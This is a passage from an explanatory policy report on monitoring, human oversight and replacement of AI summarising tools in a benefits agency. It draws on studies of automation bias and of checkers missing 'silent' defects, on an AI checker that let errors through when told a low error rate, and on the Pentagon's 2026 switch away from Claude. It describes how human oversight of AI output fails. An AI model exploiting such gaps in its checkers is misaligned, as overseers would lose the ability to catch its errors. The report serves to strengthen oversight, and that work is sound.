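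A declaration protects other people only if it leads to action they can check. After February, Anthropic no longer promised to pause unilaterally.

The benefits agency could break its own promises just as easily. When forgeries reach 2 in 1,000, next year's managers may want to spend the money on something else. Backing out would be harder if the agency had already signed an option with a supplier to build the payroll link, set the money aside, and published the signpost and the response.

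## Monitoring and human oversight between reviews

A published signpost is of little use unless someone keeps measuring it. Between reviews, the benefits agency has to find out whether its summaries are getting worse and whether the caseworkers who rely on them would notice. OMB requires agencies to monitor high-impact AI but lets each agency choose its methods and how many cases to check.

### Four ways to find errors

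| Source | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set: a few hundred of the agency's closed cases, rerun at every update | Changes in the model, its instructions or its settings | New kinds of claim, and changes in how staff use the summaries |
| Sampled checks: caseworkers compare randomly chosen live summaries with the files | Common errors in current work, including ones nobody expected | Rare errors, and errors the checker overlooks |
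| Complaints and appeals | Errors that hurt someone who notices and objects | Overpayments, and claimants who give up |
| Incident reports from staff | Unusual failures and near misses | Failures that staff don't recognise or don't want to report |

The test set has to stay the same so that a lower score means a worse system, not harder files. But a fixed test set gradually stops resembling the claims that arrive each week, so the agency also needs the sampled checks to monitor how the system handles current claims. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar check already in use, in which federal and state teams audit a random selection of unemployment insurance decisions every quarter. An agency with such an audit could add a question about the AI summary with little extra work.

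All four sources need a baseline. If 3% of summaries contain an error in May, the agency can't tell whether accuracy has declined unless it knows the usual error rate at the start. In *Beyond the Questionnaire*, Chakraborty (2026) proposes making the baseline a separate step when a system goes live. In an example about sorting letters, a department uses the first weeks to record what kinds of letters arrive, how accurately the system routes them and whether some groups wait longer. It then sets alert thresholds and hands the system over to the team that will run it. Chakraborty compared four frameworks that British departments use and found that three give little guidance on this step. All four are also vague about how departments should share what they learn from incidents. Chakraborty has not yet evaluated the proposed design in use.

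Checking each part of a system separately can miss a fault in the combined result. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) gives an example from lending. Two groups of applicants are equally creditworthy, but one has thinner records, so the estimates for that group are less certain. Every AI component lowers an applicant's score for uncertainty and then treats applicants with equal scores equally. Each component passes its own check, yet together they approve fewer people from the group with thin records. A benefits system could disadvantage claimants with irregular work and few documents in the same way, and the office running it would have to compare final decisions across groups to notice.

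### Continuous authorisation in IT security

Government IT security has the most developed system for linking monitoring to approval. Before a US federal system goes into use, a senior official must sign an authorisation to operate, accepting the security risk on the agency's behalf. Agencies traditionally repeated the full security assessment about every three years.

Under continuous authorisation, also called ongoing authorisation, the agency does the full assessment once, then tests its security controls on a rolling schedule, some daily and others once a year. The authorising official sees the results regularly, and the authorisation stands for as long as the risk is acceptable. A serious incident or major change prompts the official to reconsider it early. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes the federal security guidance, allows this only after a full first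 authorisation and with a working monitoring programme. In 2022 the Defense Department added active defence against attacks and a secure process for building software as conditions for its own systems.

The government was still extending the approach in 2025. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, began replacing written documents with automated evidence. In September the Defense Department announced a new risk management scheme based on automation and continuous monitoring, because its old process relied too much on checklists.

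AI has not fitted neatly into agencies' existing authorisation and monitoring processes. In April 2025 OMB told agencies to update these processes, where necessary, "to better address the needs of AI applications". AI systems still need an authorisation to operate, and an official decides separately whether to accept the risk of an AI use. A secure summarising tool, for example, can still leave out the payslip that decides a claim.

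Software can check many security controls by itself, such as whether a former employee's account still works, but it can't as easily check whether a summary is complete. The benefits agency could copy the schedule, the regular reports and the named official with the power to withdraw approval, but it would have to pay people to read files.

### How many files to read

Suppose caseworkers check n randomly chosen summaries and find no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero. Its 95% upper limit is the rate p at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

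(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean summaries, the error rate could still be as high as 1%.

Detecting a rise takes more work because the agency has to estimate the rate in two periods. The number of cases it needs in each is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the old error rate and p₂ the new one. The 7.85 gives the agency an 80% chance of detecting a real rise (the test's power) and a 5% chance of seeing a difference where there is none.

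| Rise in the error rate | Cases in each period | Time at ten minutes a case |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 1,140 | 190 hours |
| 2% to 3% | 3,820 | 640 hours |
| 0.2% to 0.4% | 11,700 | 1,960 hours |
| 0.02% to 0.04% | 118,000 | 19,600 hours |

When an error is ten times rarer, detecting that its rate has doubled takes about ten times as many checks. Doing the checks in the last row for just one of the two periods would occupy eleven or twelve people for a year.

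Random samples are a poor way to find rare but serious errors. Suppose one summary in 10,000 contains an error that leads the agency to wrongly stop someone's payments. With two million summaries a year, this would happen to 200 people. A random sample of 1,140 summaries would include none of these errors 89% of the time, and the agency would need to sample 30,000 for a 95% chance of including even one.

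The agency can do much better by checking the payments it stops, where the harm occurs. If it stops 20,000 payments a year, those 200 errors are one in 100 of the stopped payments, and a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one error. Checking all 20,000 stops before they take effect would take about 3,300 hours a year, or two full-time staff.

### Better models and worse checkers

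These calculations assume that checkers recognise every error they look at. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 36 people who used an AI agent to write short programs. Some programs contained a "silent" defect, which passed the automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements. Participants fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 such tasks. If the agency's caseworkers caught errors at that rate, 3,000 clean checks would rule out only error rates above about one in 390, not one in 1,000.

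Participants rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 failed tasks with a valid rating, so asking them how sure they were would not have revealed the problem. Time was a better sign, since they spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they resolved the defect and 5.8 when they didn't. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

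Checkers may get worse as the system improves, because they have fewer errors to find. Human-factors research has long shown that people watching for a signal detect it less well as it becomes rarer and the watch gets longer, as *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) notes. In a possible example from Dissanayake and colleagues, participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 results came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain, but the drop remained significant after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

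A better model can therefore leave claimants worse off. Suppose the old model makes an error in 5% of summaries and caseworkers catch 80% of the errors, so 1% of summaries still contain an error when the decision is made. The new model makes an error in 2% of summaries. If caseworkers still catch 80% of the errors, the share of summaries with an uncaught error falls to 0.4%. But if they have grown used to correct summaries and catch only 40%, it rises to 1.2%. The agency has to measure again, with each new model, what share of errors caseworkers catch.

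Even a checker who never loses concentration may let through as many errors as before. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models someone who weighs the time spent checking against the cost of a missed error. In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes on average to find, ten to repair, and 600 to sort out if the checker misses it. Checking is worthwhile only if the share of drafts with an error is above

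5 / (600 − 10) = 0.85%

The best checking time is about 12 minutes per draft if 10% of drafts contain an error, and about four minutes if 2% do. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts still go out with an error, so a model that makes fewer errors saves time without improving the final work. This depends on the checker knowing the true error rate. If the true rate is above 8.5% and the checker underestimates it tenfold, each draft takes about 12 minutes less to handle but 33.5 minutes more overall, because someone has to sort out the extra errors later.

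### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. In the experiment closest to the benefits agency's work, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (*LLMs in social services*, 2026) gave 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food benefits. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers varied the suggestions' accuracy from 53% to 100%.

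The control group answered 49% of the questions correctly. Caseworkers with the best chatbots, which were right at least 96% of the time, scored 27 points higher. But a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 18 points on questions that the control group got right 38% of the time. Accuracy fell most on easy questions, by about two-thirds. Caseworkers reported following the chatbot about 70% of the time, whatever its quality, and their estimates of its accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy.

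The caseworkers also ignored good advice, answering only 65% of the hard questions correctly even when the chatbot was always right. A general warning to distrust the AI could therefore do harm, since they needed to tell good suggestions from bad ones.

In an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. The fair AI reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it. EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, concluded from the study that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination.

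Some groups resist wrong advice better than others. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 US Military Academy cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education on an aircraft identification task. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. Neither group changed its answers significantly more often for an AI than for a human analyst, which suggests that part of what looks like automation bias is ordinary deference to advice. The cadets' military and AI training may explain their better result, but they were also better at the practice task, and the public had taken the survey three years earlier.

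*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four that didn't used experts on tasks that suited their work, while five of the nine that did used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. Experience probably helps, but the caseworkers studied by Gosciak and colleagues had four years of experience on average and were still misled. The questions they answered were unusually hard, though, and they said only about half resembled their daily work.

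The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help and corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra work. If a caseworker can approve a summary with one click but has to fill in a form to correct it, the agency should expect fewer corrections.

### When checking costs as much as the work

A person can check a model's one-page summary against a short file in ten minutes. If the model instead handles a disputed claim through weeks of letters, the checker may have to read every letter to know whether the model missed something, which is much of the caseworker's job.

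Lijo points out that the time spent checking a model's work limits how much time any model can save, however good. If a task takes 90 minutes by hand, and instructing the model, waiting for it and checking the result take 30, the work can go at most three times as fast. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, this limit is 3.6 times for GPT-5. When experts review every output and redo the failures, the actual speedup is between 1.12 and 1.39 times.

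The trial by Magesh and colleagues in Colorado's unemployment insurance office found no measurable gain in speed or quality. Eight adjudicators, who decide whether people qualify, used an AI tool in alternate weeks to draft follow-up questions for claimants and employers. Across 788 drafts, the tool saved an average of four seconds per draft, which could easily be chance. Quality reviewers who didn't know which drafts had AI help showed no clear preference. On complex cases, the time adjudicators spent editing cancelled out the time they saved on drafting. All eight still rated the tool useful, so an agency that relied on a staff survey would have reached the wrong conclusion about time and quality.

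The trial was small, and the adjudicators worked without the pressure of a backlog. Reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts in 54% of comparisons and the office's original questions in 31%. The tool might therefore help more in a busy office with inexperienced staff.

A better display may not make human oversight more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found that people missed small but important errors in an agent's record of its steps. They then designed a screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with this screen and became more confident, but they were no more accurate.

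### Choosing what to check

At each reassessment, the agency can choose among four kinds of checking for each use of the model.

| Choice | Conditions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Check every output before use | One error could do serious or lasting harm, and there are enough staff to check properly | Attention fades when errors are rare |
| Check a random sample | Errors are common enough to count and easy to correct | Errors outside the sample reach claimants |
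| Check only doubtful cases | Tests show that the warning flags pick out most errors | Errors that look normal go through |
| Check results afterwards | Errors come to light quickly, and the agency can fully reverse them | Claimants suffer the harm first |

Checking every summary can become a formality without anyone deciding that it should. Two million summaries a year, at four minutes each, would occupy nearly 80 full-time staff. If cuts leave 40, each summary gets two minutes, even though the approval still requires staff to check every one. The agency can monitor this by dividing the available staff hours by the number of summaries. When the result falls below the time a proper check takes, the agency should hire more people, reduce the number of summaries or openly choose a different kind of checking.

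When staff check only the cases that the AI flags as doubtful, errors can remain because the AI doesn't flag a wrong case or because staff fail to correct one it does flag. If the flags catch 70% of errors and staff correct 80% of those, 44% of all errors remain. The agency also needs to check a random sample of unflagged cases, because otherwise it wouldn't know how many errors the flags miss.

The quality of the flags can affect staffing more than the quality of the model. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's, a difference of 960 reviews per 10,000 cases.

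The agency also needs evidence before it stops checking each output. In Lijo's example, checking stops being worthwhile below an error rate of 0.85%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low would take 352 checked drafts in a row without an error. If a missed error cost ten times as much to sort out, it would take about 3,600. The agency has to repeat these checks for a new model, because the old model's results don't show how often the new one makes errors.

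A mix of methods makes sense for the benefits agency. The agency could check a sample of ordinary summaries, check every decision to stop a payment before it takes effect, and send badly scanned forms to a caseworker. Checking afterwards would suit minor mistakes, such as a file in the wrong folder.

### Training and testing the checkers

OMB requires agencies to train and assess the people who operate high-impact AI. The EU AI Act goes further in one respect by naming automation bias in its rules on human oversight. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications. Providers of high-risk systems must make it possible for overseers to stay aware of the bias. Awareness is hard to test, though, and the programmers who missed silent defects felt confident that they had done the job properly.

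The agency could test caseworkers directly by planting errors in the summaries they check. Airport security services do this by adding images of fake weapons to the X-rays that screeners watch. The agency could put 100 altered summaries into the normal queue over three months and count how many the caseworkers catch, using software to keep the altered summaries from affecting real decisions. If they catch 80, the true catch rate is probably between 71% and 87%. The planted errors should resemble ones the current model makes, because caseworkers who are good at spotting missing dates may not be good at spotting misread handwriting. Planted errors may also help caseworkers stay alert by giving them something to find.

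Feedback may help too. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results halfway through, the share of silent defects participants resolved rose from 28% to 51%. Practice could explain some of the rise, and participants' confidence did not become more accurate. The effect of a visible failure seemed to fade after one correct task, so planting a few errors every week will probably help more than an annual training day.

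Caseworkers also need to keep the skill they are supposed to apply. de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues list the competence of human overseers among the things an institution must actively preserve. The agency could have each caseworker summarise a few files a month without the model. New staff need this practice most, because they may never have learned to do the job without it.

### AI that helps the checkers

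AI can make human review faster and more accurate. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked requests for court rulings against defendants who had not responded. An AI assistant raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time they spent on each requirement by more than 25%.

The way an AI presents its help affects how well people decide when the AI is wrong. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested people who had to choose the right legal provision when reporting illegal online content. It compared conventional explanations of an AI's recommendation with "evaluative" help, which sets out evidence for and against the options. When the AI made an error, people with evaluative help were right 28 percentage points more often. An assistant for benefits caseworkers could similarly show them the passages that support and contradict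 a summary, and let them judge it.

An AI can also do the checking, but how well it checks may depend heavily on its instructions. Lijo gave a model financial briefs drafted by another AI, each with nine figures to check. When the instructions stated the true error rate, the model let no wrong figures through. When they stated a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. An agency could weaken its own safeguard by copying a vendor's optimistic error rate into the instructions.

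A second checker adds less protection if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose caseworkers miss 40% of errors and an AI checker misses 20%. If their misses are unrelated, 8% of errors get past both. But if caseworkers also miss every error the AI misses, 20% get past both. Shared mistakes are more likely when the same model writes and checks the summaries, because it may misread the same handwriting twice. Caseworkers can also repeat the AI checker's mistakes if they see its verdict before forming their own.

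The agency can plant errors, have caseworkers record their judgement first, and then measure how much the two sets of missed errors overlap. Successful appeals provide harder test cases, because each appeal won over a faulty summary involves an error that everyone who checked the summary missed.

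## Keeping the ability to replace or withdraw a system

If the planted errors show that caseworkers miss most of the mistakes in the summaries, the benefits agency should stop using the summaries for a while, but it may no longer be able to. *The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980) explains how institutions lose this ability. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but can't foresee its social effects. By the time they see the effects, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gives the example of a British royal commission that, early in the twentieth century, thought the most serious problem with cars was dust from untarred roads.

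Collingridge recommended making decisions that are easy to correct, since he did not think better forecasts would solve this dilemma. People can find a mistake in such a decision quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and they can soon fix it. He later listed features that make a technology hard to correct: large units, long lead times, high capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure. A benefits agency that starts with one regional office and keeps the old process running can correct a mistake far more easily than one that switches the whole country in a weekend.

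The dilemma has exceptions. Doctors warned about lead in petrol in the 1920s, and governments removed it decades after the motor industry had come to depend on it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, describes the conditions for knowledge and for control as "often in tension", which allows for such exceptions.

Collingridge's remedy also faces objections. The option that is easiest to correct may cost more or work less well, and keeping alternatives open costs money, as London's flood planners found. A later correction cannot undo every harm. Even a cheap correction may never happen, because vendors and managers who benefit from a system have reasons to defend it. The public may also defend it. Technology Liberation Front (2018), a blog sceptical of heavy regulation, notes that people quickly absorb new tools into daily life and expect better ones. The remedy therefore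 works best where errors are reversible and a named official has the authority to act on them.

### Why stopping becomes expensive

An AI model can stay easy to replace for years while the arrangements around it become much harder to change.

Staffing cuts can make a system hard to withdraw. Suppose a caseworker needs 40 minutes to handle a file with an AI summary and 60 without one. At two million files a year, the summaries save about 667,000 hours, the work of about 400 full-time staff. If the agency cuts those 400 jobs, it can't stop using the summaries without hiring people or letting claims pile up. Newer caseworkers may also lack the skill to work from full files.

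Data and processes can tie the agency to one vendor. Staff tailor their instructions to one model, and the record of past corrections may exist only in the vendor's format. A contract may commit the agency to a minimum spend or a fixed term. A replacement also needs its own tests and security approval. If the agency has no tested way to deliver the service with the AI switched off, it has to keep using a model it no longer trusts or stop part of the service.

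### The Pentagon's switch from Claude

Most replacements happen because vendors retire models on dates they announce in advance. But in 2026 the US Defense Department had to replace Anthropic's Claude because of a dispute over contract terms. Claude was part of Maven, a system run by the software company Palantir that the military uses to analyse intelligence. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the department insisted on being able to use the model for "all lawful purposes".

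On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, which barred it from military contracts.

The two sides disagree about who created the risk. The department argued that a vendor's restrictions could make a model fail during an operation. Anthropic said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. It also said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business.

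The courts have also split. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). The judge also blocked the government-wide ban but left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic was considering a further appeal.

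Replacing Claude itself at the Pentagon was expected to be quick. A source close to Palantir called it "simple" in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, expected the rest to be harder, because staff would have to remove each integration separately and any replacement would need security approval. She also worried that people would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model made different ones.

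The switch took just over seven months. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved by 10 September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Maven had moved months earlier. According to 정 (2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*), the department missed its end-of-August target because Claude was built into several systems. In early October the BBC reported, in an article carried by Prensa Libre, that the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools (*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026).

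Belfiore's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (2026) reports that Palantir's technology chief said the change had not disrupted operations. Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT. Both men had reasons to describe the switch as a success, and neither gave figures for errors or lost time. Michael's admission that relying on one model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute, is more telling. By contrast, the defence contractor Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because no part of its work depended on a single vendor, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

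The February order also covered civilian agencies. The final ruling against it came in August, when the six-month phase-out was due to end, so a benefits office using Claude could not safely have waited for that ruling before preparing a replacement.

### Chinese models and the Huawei comparison

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees warned that American companies were becoming dependent on Chinese open-weight models. Their joint report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) compares these models with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A congressional committee called that equipment a threat in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

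*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) warns that removing the Chinese models would take several years and cost billions. In their foreword, the chairs use those figures for deeply embedded foreign technology such as Huawei's, but estimate that replacing products derived from an AI model "can take months of work". Their main concern is finding all of these products, since a developer can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

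The report examines Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. According to the report, Chinese models appeal to businesses because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs its adapted models on computers in the United States. One of these models powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. None of the three companies immediately answered The Record's request for comment.

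The Huawei comparison is weaker for replacement than for detection, because replacing a model doesn't require work on masts, and a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it even if the developer withdraws it. But a public body can't remove a model it doesn't know it has, so the benefits agency could require each supplier to name the original model behind its product, and could keep its own list of where each model runs.

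### The duty to stop

OMB requires an agency to "safely discontinue" the AI function if a high-impact use does not follow the minimum practices in M-25-21. The agency must also have a plan for stopping AI that performs poorly, and stop using the AI if it can't reduce the risks properly. The requirement to discontinue covers only the AI function, so the benefits agency could switch off the summaries and keep its case-management system.

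OMB doesn't say how quickly an agency must stop using the AI, and it doesn't require the agency to rehearse the plan. An agency without a fallback may also find it easier to justify a waiver, because it can argue much more convincingly than an agency with one that pausing the AI for proper tests would block critical operations.

The 2021 text of Canada's directive on automated decisions requires departments to have contingency plans or backup systems in case an automated system at the two highest of its four impact levels is unavailable. But a plan for a two-day outage may not be enough for a permanent withdrawal, because caseworkers can postpone files for two days but not for six months.

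### Buying a system the agency can leave

The agency can make the model easier to replace by putting a layer of its own software between the case-management system and the model. The case-management system sends this layer a request for a summary. The layer adds the instructions, sends the file to whichever model the agency has chosen, and stores the result. To change models, staff adjust only the layer, though they still have to rewrite the instructions and repeat the tests.

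The agency should also own its test cases, instructions, outputs and record of corrections, and keep copies outside the vendor's systems.

For US agencies, many of these points belong in the contract under memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), which OMB's director issued on the same day as M-25-21. Some of its terms are mandatory where they apply, and others are only recommended.

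| Agencies must include or ensure | Agencies should consider or are encouraged to use |
|---|---|
| Protection against lock-in, such as portable data and models, knowledge transfer, and rights to code written under the contract | Notice before the vendor adds new AI features |
| Regular evaluation using data the agency has chosen, which the vendor should not be able to see | Performance standards that a new version must meet before release |
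| Enough access and time for the agency to finish its own tests | A return to the previous version if the new one falls short |
| No use of non-public agency data to train commercial AI without consent | Criteria for ending use of the system |

The memorandum applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and to older contracts when an agency renews or extends them. It excludes national security systems and common commercial products with AI built in, such as word processors. A summarising button in the agency's ordinary office software might therefore be excluded.

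Vought also tells agencies to ensure that the components they need stay available as long as necessary, but sets no minimum notice for retiring a model. The availability requirement is hard to meet with a hosted model that Microsoft will retire on a fixed date. An agency also can't use a right to return to the previous version once the vendor has shut that version down.

The benefits agency could therefore ask for a retirement date in the contract, help moving its data, and six months in which both models are available, because its first approval took that long. A single agency may have too little bargaining power to get these terms from a large cloud company, but several agencies buying together might get them. A software supplier that rents the model could also promise to keep the summaries running and arrange the replacement itself.

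Funding in stages gives the agency regular chances to withdraw the system. It could fund the summaries for eighteen months at a time, about the life of one model, and release the next instalment only after a review. It would set aside money for withdrawal at the start, because managers will struggle to find it once the project is in trouble. However, shorter commitments may cost more per file, and staff have to justify the spending more often.

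### What a fallback is worth

Suppose the agency prepares for the sudden loss of its model. Caseworkers would work from full files for a month while staff finish checking a standby model from a second vendor. Without this preparation, finding and approving another model would take six months.

The standby contract costs $120,000 a year. Testing the standby model twice a year takes 1,000 hours in total, or $60,000 at $60 an hour. The agency also switches the summaries off for two working days a year as a rehearsal. It handles about 8,000 files a day, and each takes 20 minutes longer without a summary, so the two days cost about $320,000 at the same hourly rate. The total is about $500,000 a year.

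| After a sudden loss of the model | No fallback | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Time without summaries | 6 months | 1 month |
| Files handled without a summary | 1,000,000 | 167,000 |
| Extra staff time | 333,000 hours | 56,000 hours |
| Cost of that time | $20 million | $3.3 million |

The fallback saves $16.7 million each time the agency needs it. It is worth paying for if

p × S > K

where p is the chance of needing it in a given year, S is the loss it avoids and K is its yearly cost. The break-even chance is K/S, or $500,000 divided by $16.7 million, which is 3% a year. The agency would break even if it needed the fallback once in 33 years.

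No reliable statistics exist for p, but the agency can estimate part of it. The agency changes models every eighteen months, so if one replacement in 20 fails its tests and the old model is then retired, that alone makes p about 3.3% a year. The risk of a government ban, a security problem or a breach of the minimum practices would add to it. The fallback is probably worth the money for this agency, though it might not be for a smaller office with fewer files.

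Rehearsals make up nearly two-thirds of the cost, so managers may want to cut them. Suppose a fallback would work every time if rehearsed, but only one time in three if not. The rehearsals then pay for themselves if the chance of needing the fallback is above 2.9% a year. Rehearsals also show how much work caseworkers can do without the model. In this example, caseworkers get through two-thirds of their usual files, so a month without summaries would leave a backlog of about seven working days.

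The calculation leaves out the harm to claimants. The agency could not hire 400 extra caseworkers immediately, so in practice much of the $20 million cost would fall on claimants as late payments. With no extra staff, about 333,000 files would be waiting after six months, compared with 56,000 after one month. Counting this harm would lower the break-even chance.

A standby model also helps only if the problem lies with the first model or its vendor. If the agency stops the summaries because caseworkers can't spot the errors in them, caseworkers may miss a second model's errors too. The agency then needs a way to work without any model for much longer than a month. It could decide in advance which claims to handle first, such as those from people with no other income, and agree with its budget office on how to pay for temporary staff.

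## Whether required reviews are carried out

A fallback lets an agency stop using an AI system, but someone still has to review the system and decide to stop using it. US agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the minimum practices in M-25-21 to every high-impact use or end that use. They must also publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year, so outsiders can see part of what they did.

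### The deadline of 3 April 2026

Federal agencies' 2025 inventories list about 3,600 AI uses, 445 of them high-impact, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). More than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Agencies began publishing the inventories in January, so this figure may not reflect work they finished just before the deadline.

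For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had complied.

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in nine compliance fields for each of 90 deployed uses; moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them |
| Labor | Reported full compliance for its one high-impact use; said it had paused or ended any use that fell short |
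| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but listed its monitoring as in progress and its independent review as incomplete |
| State | Met some of the practices for two uses, with no information about appeals; retired a third |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records system as not high-impact; had not met every practice for its one deployed high-impact use |
| Energy | Relabelled two uses as not high-impact |
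| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Had posted no update |

The four uses that Veterans Affairs withdrew may show the rule working as intended, since a tool that staff no longer use can't harm anyone. But this evidence comes from the agencies' own statements and inventory entries. The entries show that Veterans Affairs wrote something about testing for 90 uses, but they don't show whether the tests were good. NASA's statement didn't match its inventory.

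Agencies had been working on similar practices since the Biden memorandum of March 2024. Homeland Security had an unusual difficulty because a partial government shutdown had limited its work for more than 50 days. Darrell West, a researcher at Brookings, told FedScoop that this didn't excuse the department, which had known the date in advance.

FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes the update that Homeland Security posted in July. The department had more than 50 high-impact uses at various stages and had filled in most of the sections on safeguards. It did not explain what had happened since April, when OMB's rule required it to stop any use that did not meet the rule's requirements. The update also showed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been running since June 2025, although the January inventory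 listed it as not yet deployed.

### Reclassification, pilots and waivers

An agency can legitimately avoid the full set of practices by deciding that a use isn't high-impact, running it as a pilot, or obtaining a waiver.

*Reclassification* lets an agency correct a wrong label. Reviewers have limited time, so a full assessment of a simple search tool leaves them less for a system that helps decide who gets paid. The Office of Personnel Management thinks agencies have been too cautious. In an August 2026 memo, described in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), it concludes that AI is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official "independently reviews supporting data, evaluates the decisional logic" and then adopts the result.

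Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to how they treat hiring. An agency can skip the minimum practices even when an AI tool may strongly influence the decision by summarising and assessing a candidate and recommending what to do.

Agencies have often used the "principal basis" argument. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* counts 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact but then determined were not. Brookings matched 207 uses that agencies had flagged as risky in 2024 with their 2025 entries. Of these, 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. Eight other uses gained the label, a quarter of the number that lost it.

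The Department of Health and Human Services is an outlier, with two high-impact uses among nearly 450, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'*. At Veterans Affairs the share was 59%. In 2024 the health department flagged a tool for handling reports about the safety of migrant children released from its care. The tool was to recommend which reports staff should read first. A very similar entry in the 2025 inventory mentions only extracting data and checking that forms are complete, and the department determined that this use was not high-impact. The new label may be right if the tool no longer recommends an order. But if staff still read the reports in an order it suggests, an error could leave a child in danger waiting longer.

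Labels can also depend on which agency fills in the form. Brookings found that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) labelled uses as not high-impact when their output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), in the same department, labelled uses as high-impact even while noting that the output was not the sole basis. CBP later downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted what it had written about the safeguards.

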